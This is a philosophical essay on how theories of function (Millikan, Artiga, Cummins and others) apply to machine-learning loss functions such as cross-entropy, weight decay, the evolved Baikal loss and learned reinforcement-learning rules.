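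Justin Garson considers the appeal to derived functions cumbersome and indirect. On the theory he developed with David Papineau, selection doesn't require copying, since keeping some variants and discarding others is enough. Suppose a laboratory tries ten losses on its spam data and keeps the one that leaves the fewest errors. For Garson, the surviving loss could get a function directly from that selection. For Millikan, its function at this stage comes from the laboratory's intentions. The disagreement matters more for brains, where experience strengthens some connections and eliminates others, than for losses, which people usually copy as soon as they find one that works.

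### Artifacts as copied things

Beth Preston applies Millikan's direct functions to artifacts but leaves out the derived ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that functions can't originate in people's purposes, because purposes are also products of copying. People intend to make plates only in a culture that already has them. Likewise, a student who wants to train a classifier with a low cross-entropy picked up that goal from courses and tutorials, which teach it because earlier people trained that way. A drawback of Preston's view is that an untried loss has no proper function, however clear its inventor's purpose.

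Crawford Elder argues that kinds of artifact are as independent of our minds as many natural kinds are. He calls both *copied kinds*, whose members share a characteristic shape, a function that explains why the shape gets copied, and a characteristic place among other things. Households copy floor lamps from one another, for example, because lamps of that shape, placed among the furniture, help people get around in the dark. The artisan has intentions, but Elder holds that the history of copying "shapes his shaping".

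Cross-entropy has the shape and placement that Elder requires of a copied kind. Its formula is always the same, and it sits between the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities and the step that computes corrections. It is harder to show that people copy it because of what it does. Elder admits that neckties don't form a copied kind, because they don't appear to have a proper function.

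Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, makes a fuller case for treating artifacts like organisms. Eaton thinks that makers' goals are usually a good guide to what a thing is for, but that it would take something like magic to put those goals into an inanimate object. Selection is a cause that science already recognizes. Eaton compares the development of tools to the breeding of plants and animals, in which people choose which individuals reproduce. Inventors, manufacturers and users similarly start with a variety of tools, reject those that serve them badly, and modify and reproduce those that serve them well. The table fork, for example, developed through small changes to other utensils, and no single inventor gave it a purpose.

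Eaton counts an artifact as successful if some members of the society value its performance, whether or not its maker had that performance in mind. Eaton concedes that artifacts, unlike organisms, don't reproduce themselves and have no genes. These differences matter little for losses, since the theory requires only that people copy some variants rather than others because of what the variants do. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether people have copied losses in this way.

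### How cross-entropy spread

Cross-entropy is another name for the negative log-likelihood discussed earlier. To train on it, a network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a language model, the "right answer" is whatever piece of text came next.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained their networks in 1986 on squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the desired output. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, suggested treating the desired outputs as probabilities and using a form of cross-entropy instead, which markedly shortened training on a small artificial problem.

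Suppose the filter gives a spam message a probability of 0.01 of being spam. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is p − 1, or −0.99, which is a strong push in the right direction. If the filter instead uses squared error on the probability, (1 − p)², the slope is −2p(1 − p)², or about −0.02, so the push is about fifty times weaker on a message that the filter gets badly wrong. This happens because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nearly flat at its ends, and the logarithm in cross-entropy cancels that flatness.

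Later researchers found similar trouble on real tasks. In *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013) compared the two losses on speech and handwriting recognition. Training on squared error didn't reach a good solution from random starting weights, but it did slightly better than cross-entropy when the weights came from earlier training. Goodfellow and colleagues report in their textbook that cross-entropy gradually replaced squared error as ideas spread between statisticians and machine-learning researchers, and that the change greatly improved networks that output probabilities.

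Many people then used cross-entropy without choosing it, because it was built into their software. The neural-network classifier in the scikit-learn library offers only cross-entropy. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a user who gives a standard language model the right answers gets a cross-entropy loss without having to specify one.

At least four things could explain all this copying, and each would leave different traces:

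| Possible reason for copying | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Networks trained on other losses make more mistakes under the same conditions |
| Faster training | Other losses learn slowly or get stuck |
| Usable probabilities | People who need probabilities keep to cross-entropy more than people who only need the top answer |
| Habit | People keep cross-entropy without comparing it, even where another loss does as well |

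### Squared loss tries again

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification Tasks* (Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin, 2020) tests the common belief that cross-entropy gives better classifiers than squared loss. Hui and Belkin took established networks for text, speech and images, kept the settings from earlier papers, and trained each network with both losses. For squared loss, they dropped the conversion to probabilities and compared the raw scores with their desired values. On tasks with many classes, they also rescaled the squared loss to put more weight on the correct class.

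Squared loss did as well as cross-entropy or better in most of the text and speech experiments, even when Hui and Belkin gave both losses the same amount of computation. Its results also varied less with the random starting weights. Cross-entropy did slightly better on images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the network ResNet-50 got about 76% of test images right with either loss. The network EfficientNet got about 77% right with cross-entropy and roughly two points less with squared loss.

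If anything, the design favored cross-entropy, because researchers had mostly chosen the published settings while training on it. Eaton borrows the biologist Richard Lewontin's idea that organisms shape the environments to which they adapt. Once people had forks, they cooked food that suited forks, which made forks even more useful. Similarly, researchers who train on cross-entropy keep the network designs that do well with it. We would expect this to matter for EfficientNet, because its basic layout came from an automated search over designs.

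Hui and Belkin's experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people were still copying cross-entropy in 2020 because careful comparisons had shown that it made fewer errors on text and speech. It doesn't show that they were wrong to adopt it. The earlier comparisons mostly used squared error after converting outputs to probabilities, which produces the weak slopes, whereas Hui and Belkin removed the conversion. Cross-entropy may have won because it trained well in networks whose outputs were probabilities, and lost part of that advantage when researchers learned to use squared loss differently.

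*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with nine losses and related penalties, including squared error. Several beat plain cross-entropy on ImageNet, but plain cross-entropy did substantially better when the team froze the trained networks and reused their internal features on other image collections. The advantage mostly disappeared when they retrained the whole network on the new task. Reusable features could therefore have helped cross-entropy spread even if nobody chose it for that reason, though this experiment alone can't establish that they did.

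Hui, Belkin and Stephen Wright (2023), in *Cut Your Losses with Squentropy*, combined cross-entropy with squared error by adding to the cross-entropy a squared penalty on the scores of the wrong classes. They reported better accuracy than with either loss alone on most of their tasks. Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, applied cross-entropy to a reinforcement learning problem for which researchers usually use squared error. In this problem, a network learns to predict how much reward will follow from an action. The team divided the range of values into bins, treated the prediction as classification, and found that cross-entropy gave better performance, especially in larger networks. Anyone who adopts the method because of those results is selecting the loss for an effect, as Eaton's account requires.

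### Why language models are a special case

Cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities both give honest probabilities, so that property alone doesn't explain why people select cross-entropy over squared error. If 30% of the messages containing some phrase are spam, the probability that minimizes the average loss on those messages is 0.3 under either formula.

Cross-entropy is also useful for language models because its values can be summed meaningfully. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three successive words. The probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.01. The three losses are 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303, which add up to 4.605, the negative natural logarithm of 0.01. So lowering the total cross-entropy is the same as raising the probability of the training text. Squared errors on the three words don't combine into anything comparable.

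People also need a language model's probabilities, since the model typically writes by drawing the next word from them, whereas a spam filter only needs to give a yes or no. Eaton holds that selection shaped the human outer ear for collecting sound and the Basset Hound's long flap for trapping scent. I find it plausible that a loss's function can vary in the same way. Cross-entropy might be for fitting probabilities in language models, and for keeping training from getting stuck in the case of image classifiers.

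### Weight decay, a penalty that changed its job

The Basset Hound is also Eaton's example of a change of function. Breeders first selected its long ears because they helped the dog track small game. Few owners hunt with Bassets now, but breeders still select for the ears because people find them cute, so the ears have a new function even though they look the same. Eaton makes a similar point about the phonograph. Edison promoted it mainly for tasks such as dictation, but people soon reproduced it for playing music.

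*Weight decay* may be an example of this in machine learning. Engineers either add a penalty on large weights to the loss or shrink every weight slightly at each training step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.01, each weight loses a thousandth of its value per step. A weight of 2 that received no other updates would fall to about 0.74 after a thousand steps.

Weight decay was originally used to prevent *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved for simple linear networks that the penalty suppresses parts of the weights that the examples don't require, and that the right amount of it reduces the influence of noise in the training answers. Such a penalty should usually make the model fit its training examples slightly worse but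 do better on new ones.

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, lowered their image network's error on the training examples themselves, so its benefit was not limited to preventing overfitting. Many later networks rescale their internal signals so that the overall size of a layer's weights doesn't affect its output. Penalizing the size of those weights can't make the model simpler, but it does affect training. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so each training step is half as long and changes the direction of the weights only a quarter as much. Weight decay keeps the steps effective by keeping the weights small.

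*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that weight decay helps modern networks by altering the dynamics of training, not by restraining the model directly. Image networks are trained on the same pictures many times. For these networks, the paper's experiments suggest that weight decay changes the course of training so that the random fluctuations of gradient descent lead to solutions that do better on new pictures. Large language models are trained on most of their text only about once, so they have little chance to overfit it. When the team trained a small language model, moderate weight decay lowered the training loss and prevented sudden breakdowns in runs that used a low-precision number format.

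Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) support part of this explanation in *Rotational Equilibrium*. They found that weight decay brings a network's layers into a balance in which each training step rotates their weights by a similar amount, and that this balance accounts for much of weight decay's benefit.

These findings concern what weight decay does, but its function has changed only if people now copy it because it does this. The stated reasons were slower to change. The 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, says that the model's weight decay of 0.1 was meant to provide a small amount of regularization, the usual term for measures against overfitting. That statement counts heavily on an intentional theory, but it doesn't settle the matter on Millikan's. If engineers kept weight decay because runs with it reached a lower loss and broke down less often, then its function in language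 models is to keep training effective, even if they all thought that it prevented overfitting.

The historical evidence for that condition is incomplete because laboratories seldom publish the trials that led to their settings. Weight decay may also have always helped training in some networks without anyone separating the two effects. In that case, researchers discovered a function it already had, and its function did not change.

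### Several effects at once

People who copy cross-entropy copy all its effects together: strong corrections, fitted probabilities, wider margins, and fewer errors. If copying determines the function, we seem to need a way to tell which of these effects they copied it for.

The difficulty of identifying a thing's function comes partly from assuming that it has only one. Millikan allows a thing to have a set of proper functions, and Roloff describes how they can relate. Blood carries oxygen and nutrients at the same time. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and, at other times, afloat. Other functions form a series, in which a thing does one by first doing another. Strong corrections, a falling loss and fewer errors form such a series, so we don't need to choose between them. Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* argues that attention to such details of the theory answers several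 common objections, including that it leaves functions indeterminate.

The series doesn't help with effects that merely accompany one another. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this kind of case with a child's toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since a small red ball would also reach the bottom. Hui and Belkin's experiment is like adding the red ball, because it separates the low error rate from the particular formula. On text and speech, the low error rate doesn't depend on cross-entropy.

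But an experiment in 2020 can't show what influenced people in 1995. If nobody at the time compared losses that differed in only one of the two effects, there may be no fact about which effect they selected for. I don't think this refutes the theory.

 The same thing can happen with organs, and it leaves the other functions in place.

A series of effects also raises the question of which ones count as functions. Fewer errors may bring a company more customers, and more customers may be why it reuses the recipe. Karen Neander has argued, for biological traits, that we should name the effect most specific to the part. By that rule, cross-entropy's function would be to supply corrections, and keeping errors rare would be a function of the whole recipe. Millikan's rough definition has no such restriction, so keeping errors rare could also be a function of the loss.

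### Copying out of habit

A user who accepts a library's default loss function has not compared it with alternatives. If most copying happens this way, people may be reproducing cross-entropy out of convention, as they do neckties, and not for its effect. It would then have no function under the etiological theory.

A defender can answer that selection doesn't require every copier to choose. Eaton stresses that natural selection is only a process of elimination, in which nobody chooses. Copying a loss out of habit works the same way if people drop the losses that fail. Engineers whose training stalled with squared error on probabilities gave it up, and those whose networks trained well on cross-entropy had no reason to look further, so their inattention is partly an effect of cross-entropy's success.

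This answer works only where some variants really did drop out. Millikan's theory depends on what happened, so it isn't enough that people *would* have abandoned cross-entropy had it failed. The comparisons of 1988 and 2013 are evidence that it once beat real competitors. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that only the recent history of selection should count, so that a trait can lose its function when selection stops maintaining it. On that version, the adoption of cross-entropy decades ago matters less than whether anyone still tests it against alternatives. People evidently still do in reinforcement learning, but in ordinary classifiers trained with default settings, cross-entropy may have partly lost its function.

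Laboratories also copy whole recipes. A laboratory that imitates a successful language model takes over its loss, its optimizer and its weight decay of 0.1 together. The recipe's success explains why every part was copied, including parts that contributed nothing, much as a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one. To credit a part with a function, we need evidence that it made the recipe work better. D'Angelo and colleagues tried to provide that evidence for weight decay.

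Sometimes an ingredient spreads because people wrongly believe that it works. Artiga mentions bug zappers, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes, although there is evidence that they do this poorly and may even increase the number. If no bug zapper ever reduced mosquitoes, then reducing them isn't the zappers' function on a strict etiological theory, because no earlier success explains the copying. Artiga's own theory combines copying with intention. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced a kind of thing partly because it did F, and someone who controls the particular item also intends it to do F. When only one of these conditions holds, the case is more marginal. If everyone copied a loss in the false belief that it reduced errors, reducing errors would be its function only in this marginal sense, because of their intentions alone.

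## Loss functions found by automated search

For most losses, the people who designed the formula and the people who copied it wanted much the same thing from it, so it is hard to tell whether purpose or copying gives the loss its function. The two are easier to separate when a computer program finds the formula, because the formula may work for reasons that nobody had in mind. We can then ask whether anyone intended the effect that makes the formula work, whether the formula was selected over other variants because of that effect, and whether it already had a function the first time it was used to train a network.

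### The Baikal loss

In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019) searched for loss functions using genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best-performing formulas. The formulas could contain 1, −1, the target value x for a class (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and the probability y that the network gives that class. The search could add, subtract, multiply or divide these, and take logarithms, squares and square roots. It could therefore produce cross-entropy, which is −x log(y) for each class.

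The search kept a population of 80 formulas, initially random. For each one, the program trained a small network for 2,000 steps to recognize MNIST handwritten digits, using the formula as the loss. The network's accuracy on digits held out of training was the formula's *fitness*. Formulas that left out x or y got a fitness of zero, as did those that made training break down. The six fittest passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program filled most of the other places by swapping random parts between fit formulas, with occasional random changes. A second program then tuned the coefficients of the best formula.

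One run of this search produced a loss that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named Baikal, because its plot resembles the bed of Lake Baikal. It is the average over classes of −ln(y) + x/y, where y is the predicted probability of the class and x is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a spam filter that assigns probability p to the correct answer, the loss is −ln(p) + 1/p − ln(1 − p), ignoring a constant factor of one half.

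| Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 12.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 3.386 |
| 0.71 | 0.342 | 2.989 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 3.519 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 5.625 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the filter gives the right answer a higher probability. Baikal is lowest when that probability is about 0.71 and then rises, so a filter that gives the right answer 99% has a higher loss than one that gives it 50%. With ten digits, Baikal is lowest when the network gives the right digit a probability of about 0.32 and each of the others about 0.08. The right digit still ranks first, but these numbers are not reliable estimates of how likely each digit is.

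Nevertheless, Baikal outperformed cross-entropy. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained ten networks with each loss for the full 20,000 steps. On 10,000 test digits, the networks averaged about 101 errors with cross-entropy, 67 with Baikal, and 53 with the tuned version. Baikal's advantage was larger when there were fewer training examples. It also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs that the search had not used.

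### Why Baikal works

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen were surprised that a loss could help by rising as right answers became more confident. They argued that this keeps the network from becoming too sure of its training examples and so reduces overfitting. As evidence, they cited Baikal's larger advantage on small datasets and the outputs of networks trained on the tuned version, which stayed away from the extremes much as they do under a hand-made penalty on confidence. In *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020), they proved that training with Baikal doesn't settle at zero training error. When the error gets very close to zero, the updates push the weights away again.

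The proof shows that Baikal resists overconfidence, but not that this is why it beat cross-entropy. Part of its advantage may simply come from larger corrections early in training. The formulas in the 2020 paper imply that when an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, Baikal's corrections are ten times as large as cross-entropy's. The digit experiments used the same step size for both losses, so the networks trained on Baikal would have changed much faster at first.

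Fast early learning mattered a great deal in the search. After 2,000 steps, a network had seen each training digit fewer than four times, so it had little opportunity to overfit. At that point, accuracy on the held-out digits was 97.00% with cross-entropy and 98.38% with Baikal. This gap is about four times the gap on the test digits after full training.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen wanted accurate networks and fast learning, and the wish for speed was one reason they cut the trials short. They did not intend Baikal to resist overconfidence, since they discovered that effect afterwards by studying the formula. If the resistance helped Baikal do well in the short trials, the search selected Baikal partly for it. If large early corrections explain those results, the resistance merely came along with them, like the green color of the small balls in Sober's toy. Repeating the 2,000-step comparison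 with the best step size for each loss would help to decide between the two explanations.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Researchers want the agent to collect as much reward as possible, and they usually write the rule that uses its experience to correct its behavior. The web page *disco rl*, for a *Nature* article by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes replacing the hand-written rule with a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to compute the loss that the agent then minimizes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented an earlier method that aimed to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

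The meta-network starts with random weights, so its rule is useless at first. Many agents learn with the same rule, each in its own environment. From their performance, the team computes a *meta-gradient*, which estimates how the agents' results would change if each weight of the meta-network changed slightly. The team adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the process. They named the rule found on 57 Atari games Disco57. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, the best reported version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34 billion in total.

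The team then used the finished rule, Disco57, to train new agents. It did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of environments that the team had not used to develop it. The team developed a second rule, Disco103, using those environments as well as the Atari games, and tested it on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that, in their own comparisons, their rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them on a number of benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the team added environments.

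Agents trained this way also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The team found that these predictions pick up coming events, such as large rewards. They had wanted agents to develop useful predictions, but hadn't intended these in particular. It is also harder to work out why such a rule works, because a meta-network has no short formula to plot, whereas anyone can plot Baikal and see where it turns upward. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compare ways of finding such rules on several factors, including interpretability.

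Selection is less clear for Disco57 than for the genetic search, which tried many formulas and dropped most of them. A meta-gradient adjusts a single rule by calculating the effects of small changes, without trying the alternatives. Garson's kind of selection requires discarded variants, and here most of the alternatives never existed. If the team compared several saved versions and kept the best, that would count as selection, but it would explain very little of what the rule contains. It is more natural to say that Disco57 got its first function from the team's purpose of helping agents learn.

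Other researchers can now copy Disco103 because the team published its weights, but copying a rule to study it is different from copying it because it works. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tried Disco103 where several agents learn together. It behaved differently from a hand-designed method, and judging by 432 runs with various settings, poor tuning was not the cause. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) removed an auxiliary part of the Disco rule and trained agents on the simple game Catch. When the game's rules stayed the same, the removal made almost no difference to final scores on an 8×8 grid but lowered them by about 0.76 on a normalized scale on a 16×16 grid. Since a part can matter little in one environment and a lot in another, a good average over 57 games doesn't show what each part of the rule contributed.

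### Losses that language models propose

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searches for losses for *unlearning*, which means removing the influence of certain texts from a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes candidate losses as short pieces of code. The system tries each one on the model that is supposed to forget and scores it, with equal weight on forgetting and on keeping other abilities. It then returns the best candidates and their results to Qwen, which writes variations on them.

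On TOFU, a test that uses invented authors, the model scored 0.65 for its remaining abilities with the best loss found by search. It scored 0.57 with NPO and 0.58 with SimNPO, two hand-made losses. The new loss also scored a perfect 1.00 on a measure of forgetting that rises as the model's answers share less wording with the forgotten texts.

That perfect score is a little suspicious, because a model that had never trained on those texts scored only 0.61. Even that model's answers shared some wording with the correct ones. The selected loss therefore made answers less like the forgotten texts than if the model had never seen them. Batorski and Swoboda said they wanted to remove the texts' influence, but their score keeps rising as overlap falls, even below the level of a model that never had that influence. On the intentional theory, the loss is for removing the influence, but on the etiological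 theory there is a good case that it is for making answers as unlike the texts as possible, because that helped it get selected.

Selection may not have been necessary for a good loss, though. Batorski and Swoboda report that some of Qwen's first proposals could compete with established losses before any refinement. Nobody had copied these formulas, so if they had a function, it came from the researchers' intentions or, if language models can intend things, Qwen's.

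Code written by a language model may not reveal a purpose either. *DiscoGen* (2026) includes a loss, written by an AI agent, for training language models. It combines *label smoothing*, which discourages the model from being too certain, with a penalty on spread-out probabilities, which encourages certainty. *DiscoGen* describes these aims as conflicting, yet the loss did especially well on problems outside the search. The comments in the code name the two terms but don't explain the reason for combining them.

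### Artiga's two scales

In Artiga's dual-aspect theory, whether an effect is a thing's function depends on whether people copy the thing for that effect and whether they intend it to have that effect. Both conditions can be matters of degree, so Artiga draws them as the two axes of a graph. A paradigm function scores high on both axes, a marginal function scores high on only one, and an effect that scores on neither is not a function.

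Driving nails is a paradigm function of hammers because people make hammers for that purpose (intention) and keep copying them because they work (reproduction). Amulets score high only on intention, since people make them to protect against the evil eye but no amulet has ever done so. Totem poles score high only on reproduction, since people keep copying them because they strengthen group identity but don't make them mainly for that purpose. A rock that happens to block the wind scores on neither.

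Since the scales apply to effects, one loss can appear at several points on the graph:

| Effect | Reproduced because of it? | Intended? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hinge loss keeps errors rare | Yes, widely | Yes | Hammer |
| Baikal keeps errors rare | A little: its makers reused it after it did well | Yes | Between amulet and hammer |
| Baikal resists overconfidence | A little, if this helped it to win | Not at first | Totem pole, with less copying |
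| An untried loss keeps errors rare | No | Yes | Amulet |

Anyone who has read the 2020 paper can now choose the Baikal loss because it resists overconfidence. If enough people did, resisting overconfidence would come closer to being Baikal's function, as driving nails is a hammer's.

The untried loss has the same position on Artiga's scales as the amulet, even though it may turn out to work, because the scales record intentions and past copying, not whether a thing can do its job. An absurd loss that scores each message by its length would also have the marginal function of reducing errors, provided its inventor sincerely meant it to. Houkes and Vermaas would object that a claim about function needs some support. Artiga replies that a homeopathic remedy has the function of curing disease, and that scientists assume it has this function when they call it ineffective. Artiga also expects absurd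 cases to be rare, because people are usually reasonable about what things can do.

Unlike Garson, Artiga does not require competition. An umbrella would have the same function even if no other model of umbrella had ever existed, because people would still copy it because it keeps off the rain. So if people start using Disco103 because their agents learn well with it, driving that learning will become a paradigm function of the rule, however few rival rules there were during discovery.

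### Can the first specimen have a function?

Artiga's example of a new thing with a function is Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which was already for fastening clothes. Artiga thinks even a prototype that didn't work would have had that function. Preston recognizes only functions that come from copying or from what a thing actually contributes to a larger system, so she has to deny that such a prototype had one. Artiga also holds that an effect is not a function of the first specimen if nobody intended it and nobody has copied the thing because of it. On that view, resisting overconfidence was not yet a function of Baikal when it first trained a network.

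Baikal was first used inside the search, before any person had seen the formula. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen intended the search to find a good loss, but they did not yet intend this particular formula to keep errors rare. In the same way, someone who tries every key on a ring intends to open the door, but doesn't intend the third key in particular to open it. It seems better to say that Baikal was being tested during the search, and that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen came to intend it to keep errors rare when they picked it out and trained full networks with it. By then it already had a record of trials, so it started with better support than a loss that somebody invents on a hunch.

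On Millikan's theory of derived functions, a search can give a formula a function even if nobody thought about that formula, much as a chameleon's color-changing mechanism gives a function to a new shade of brown. The search is supposed to find a formula that gives high accuracy on whatever data it receives. If the data are handwritten digits, the formula it finds is supposed to make networks good at reading digits. The search program was new, so it got its function from its makers' intentions, though it was built from older search methods that people had copied because they worked.

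Artiga objects that Millikan's theory can give an artifact two functions with the same content. On this theory, an umbrella has the function of keeping off rain because people intend it to, and has it again because they copied earlier umbrellas that did. Baikal would also have two such functions if it were widely copied. Artiga's account is tidier because it replaces the two with a single function, which can be more or less central.

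Suppose a company sells a service that builds spam filters without supervision. The service invents ten losses, tries each on the customer's old mail, and trains the final filter with the best one. The customer wants few misfiled messages but has never heard of loss functions, and nobody at the company looks at the formulas. On Artiga's theory, the winning loss has little claim to a function, because nobody has an intention about it and the only copying is its reuse after the trial. On Millikan's theory, its function is to keep errors rare, because the service is supposed to use it to do that. Millikan's answer seems better here. The loss is in the final recipe because it kept errors rare in the trial, and if it stopped doing so, the company's engineers would have good reason to say it was malfunctioning.

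## Function as a role in the training system

On the *system theory*, a thing's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it, so the function of a loss is what it contributes to training. An engineer repairing the unsupervised filter-building service will want to know this contribution and how the training works. The makers' purposes and the history of copying help very little with either.

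### Cummins's definition

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave this theory its best-known form in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He rejected the assumption, which he found in almost all earlier accounts, that a thing's function explains why it is there. Freshwater protozoans, for example, have a contractile vacuole, a small structure that expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Cummins thinks the structure is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so the reason can't be that it expels excess water.

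What a function does explain, for Cummins, is how a larger system manages to do something. On his definition, a part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if two conditions hold:

- The part is capable of doing F in that system.
- The analysis appropriately and adequately explains how the system can do G, partly by citing the part's capacity to do F.

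An analysis here breaks a capacity down into simpler ones that, exercised in the right order, amount to the original. In Cummins's clearest example, an assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do one job and the jobs are done in a certain order. A worker can also whistle, but whistling isn't the worker's function on the line, because it isn't part of any explanation of how the line makes cars. If the line makes several products, an ability that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function in making another, which is why the definition includes the phrase "relative to an analysis".

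Cummins allows that the function of an artifact's part can explain why it is there. A sundial has an upright pointer because its shadow shows the time, which was the reason someone put it there. But he also imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, where local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Its function is to show the time, although nobody put it there for that purpose. Similarly, people's reasons for including the hinge loss in a recipe explain why it is there, but its function depends on what it does in the recipe.

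### A training run taken apart

Take as the system one run of the spam filter's recipe, and as its capacity the ability to turn a model with random weights into a filter that makes few errors. A simple analysis has five steps:

1. The model computes scores for a small batch of messages.
2. The loss function converts each score and its label into a number, and the computer finds the slope of that number with respect to the score.
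3. The computer works backwards from these slopes to a slope for every weight.
4. The optimizer moves each weight a small step.
5. From time to time, the program counts errors on held-out mail, and it ends the run when the count begins to climb.

The loss plays its role in step 2. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 with respect to the margin for messages whose margin is below 1, and a slope of zero for the rest. It therefore determines which messages affect the weight update, in which direction, and how strongly.

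These steps don't use the *value* of the loss. If the filter's makers added 5 to the hinge loss at every margin, its slopes wouldn't change, and the same run would produce an identical filter. The value matters for other capacities the system may have.

| Capacity of the system | What the loss contributes | Effect of adding 5 to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a filter that makes few errors | The direction and size of each correction | None |
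| Letting engineers notice a breakdown | A number on a chart, which may jump when training goes wrong | The whole chart moves up |
| Ending the run when the loss falls below 0.1 | The cue to stop | The run never stops |

The last row applies only to recipes with that stopping rule. In the five-step recipe above, the error count determines when training stops, so the hinge loss has no stopping function there. The same formula can thus have different functions in two laboratories that differ only in how they decide when to stop.

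On Cummins's definition, the function of a surrogate loss is what it contributes to a capacity of the training system, and what it contributes is slopes. Being minimized is something the optimizer does to the loss, so it isn't the loss's function. The loss contributes slopes whether we are explaining how the run produces a good filter or how it reaches a low hinge loss, so what the slopes are for depends on which of these capacities we choose to explain.

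De Ridder's *Functional explanation for technical artifacts* extends Cummins's account by nesting one analysis inside another. A CD player can play music partly because its laser reads the bumps on the disc. We can then ask how the laser does that, and so on until we reach general laws. De Ridder adds that some explanations appeal to a part's structure rather than to further capacities. With the hinge loss, we reach this kind of explanation almost immediately. The loss gives a constant push below a margin of 1 because its graph is a straight line there.

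### A loss that does not measure performance

For the hinge loss, useful slopes and informative values mostly go together, because a lower average on the same messages puts a lower ceiling on the number of errors. In reinforcement learning, a loss can have useful slopes even when its values don't measure performance at all. Many agents there have a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Policy gradient* methods let the agent act for a while, then make its actions more probable in proportion to the reward that came with them. Training software is built to minimize losses, so programmers write a formula that produces this adjustment. For each action the agent took, they multiply the logarithm of its probability by the reward the agent collected, and the "loss" is minus the average of these products.

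OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, puts "loss" in quotation marks because this formula differs from a usual loss function in two ways. People normally define a loss on a fixed set of data, but here the data must come from the agent's latest behavior. A loss also normally evaluates the performance that people care about, whereas this formula doesn't approximate the expected reward. The formula is useful for its slope. At the agent's current weights, and with data collected using those weights, that slope is on average exactly minus the slope of the expected reward.

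Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and presses the rewarded button with probability p. Its expected reward is p. Pressing the rewarded button adds −ln p to the loss, and pressing the other adds nothing because its reward is zero. The expected loss on a new try is therefore −p ln p.

| Probability of the paying button | Expected reward | Expected loss on fresh tries |
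|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

The agent improves with each row of the table, while the loss rises and then falls. An engineer who watched only the loss would at first think training was making the agent worse. The agent at 0.1 has a lower loss than the agent at 0.5, though it earns a fifth as much.

Gradient descent improves the agent anyway, because the computer treats the tries it has collected as fixed. At p = 0.1, about a tenth of the tries were presses of the paying button, so the computer uses the loss −0.1 × ln p and holds the 0.1 constant. The slope of this loss at p = 0.1 is −1 and the slope of the expected reward is +1, so a step that lowers the loss raises the reward. If the 0.1 varied with p, the loss would be −p ln p, whose slope at p = 0.1 is about +1.3, and gradient descent would push p down toward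 zero.

Programmers can also change the value of this loss without changing its expected slope. If they subtract 0.5 from both rewards, the expected loss at p = 0.1 drops from 0.230 to 0.068, but the expected slope stays at −1. They often subtract such a *baseline* because a well-chosen one makes the estimated slopes less noisy.

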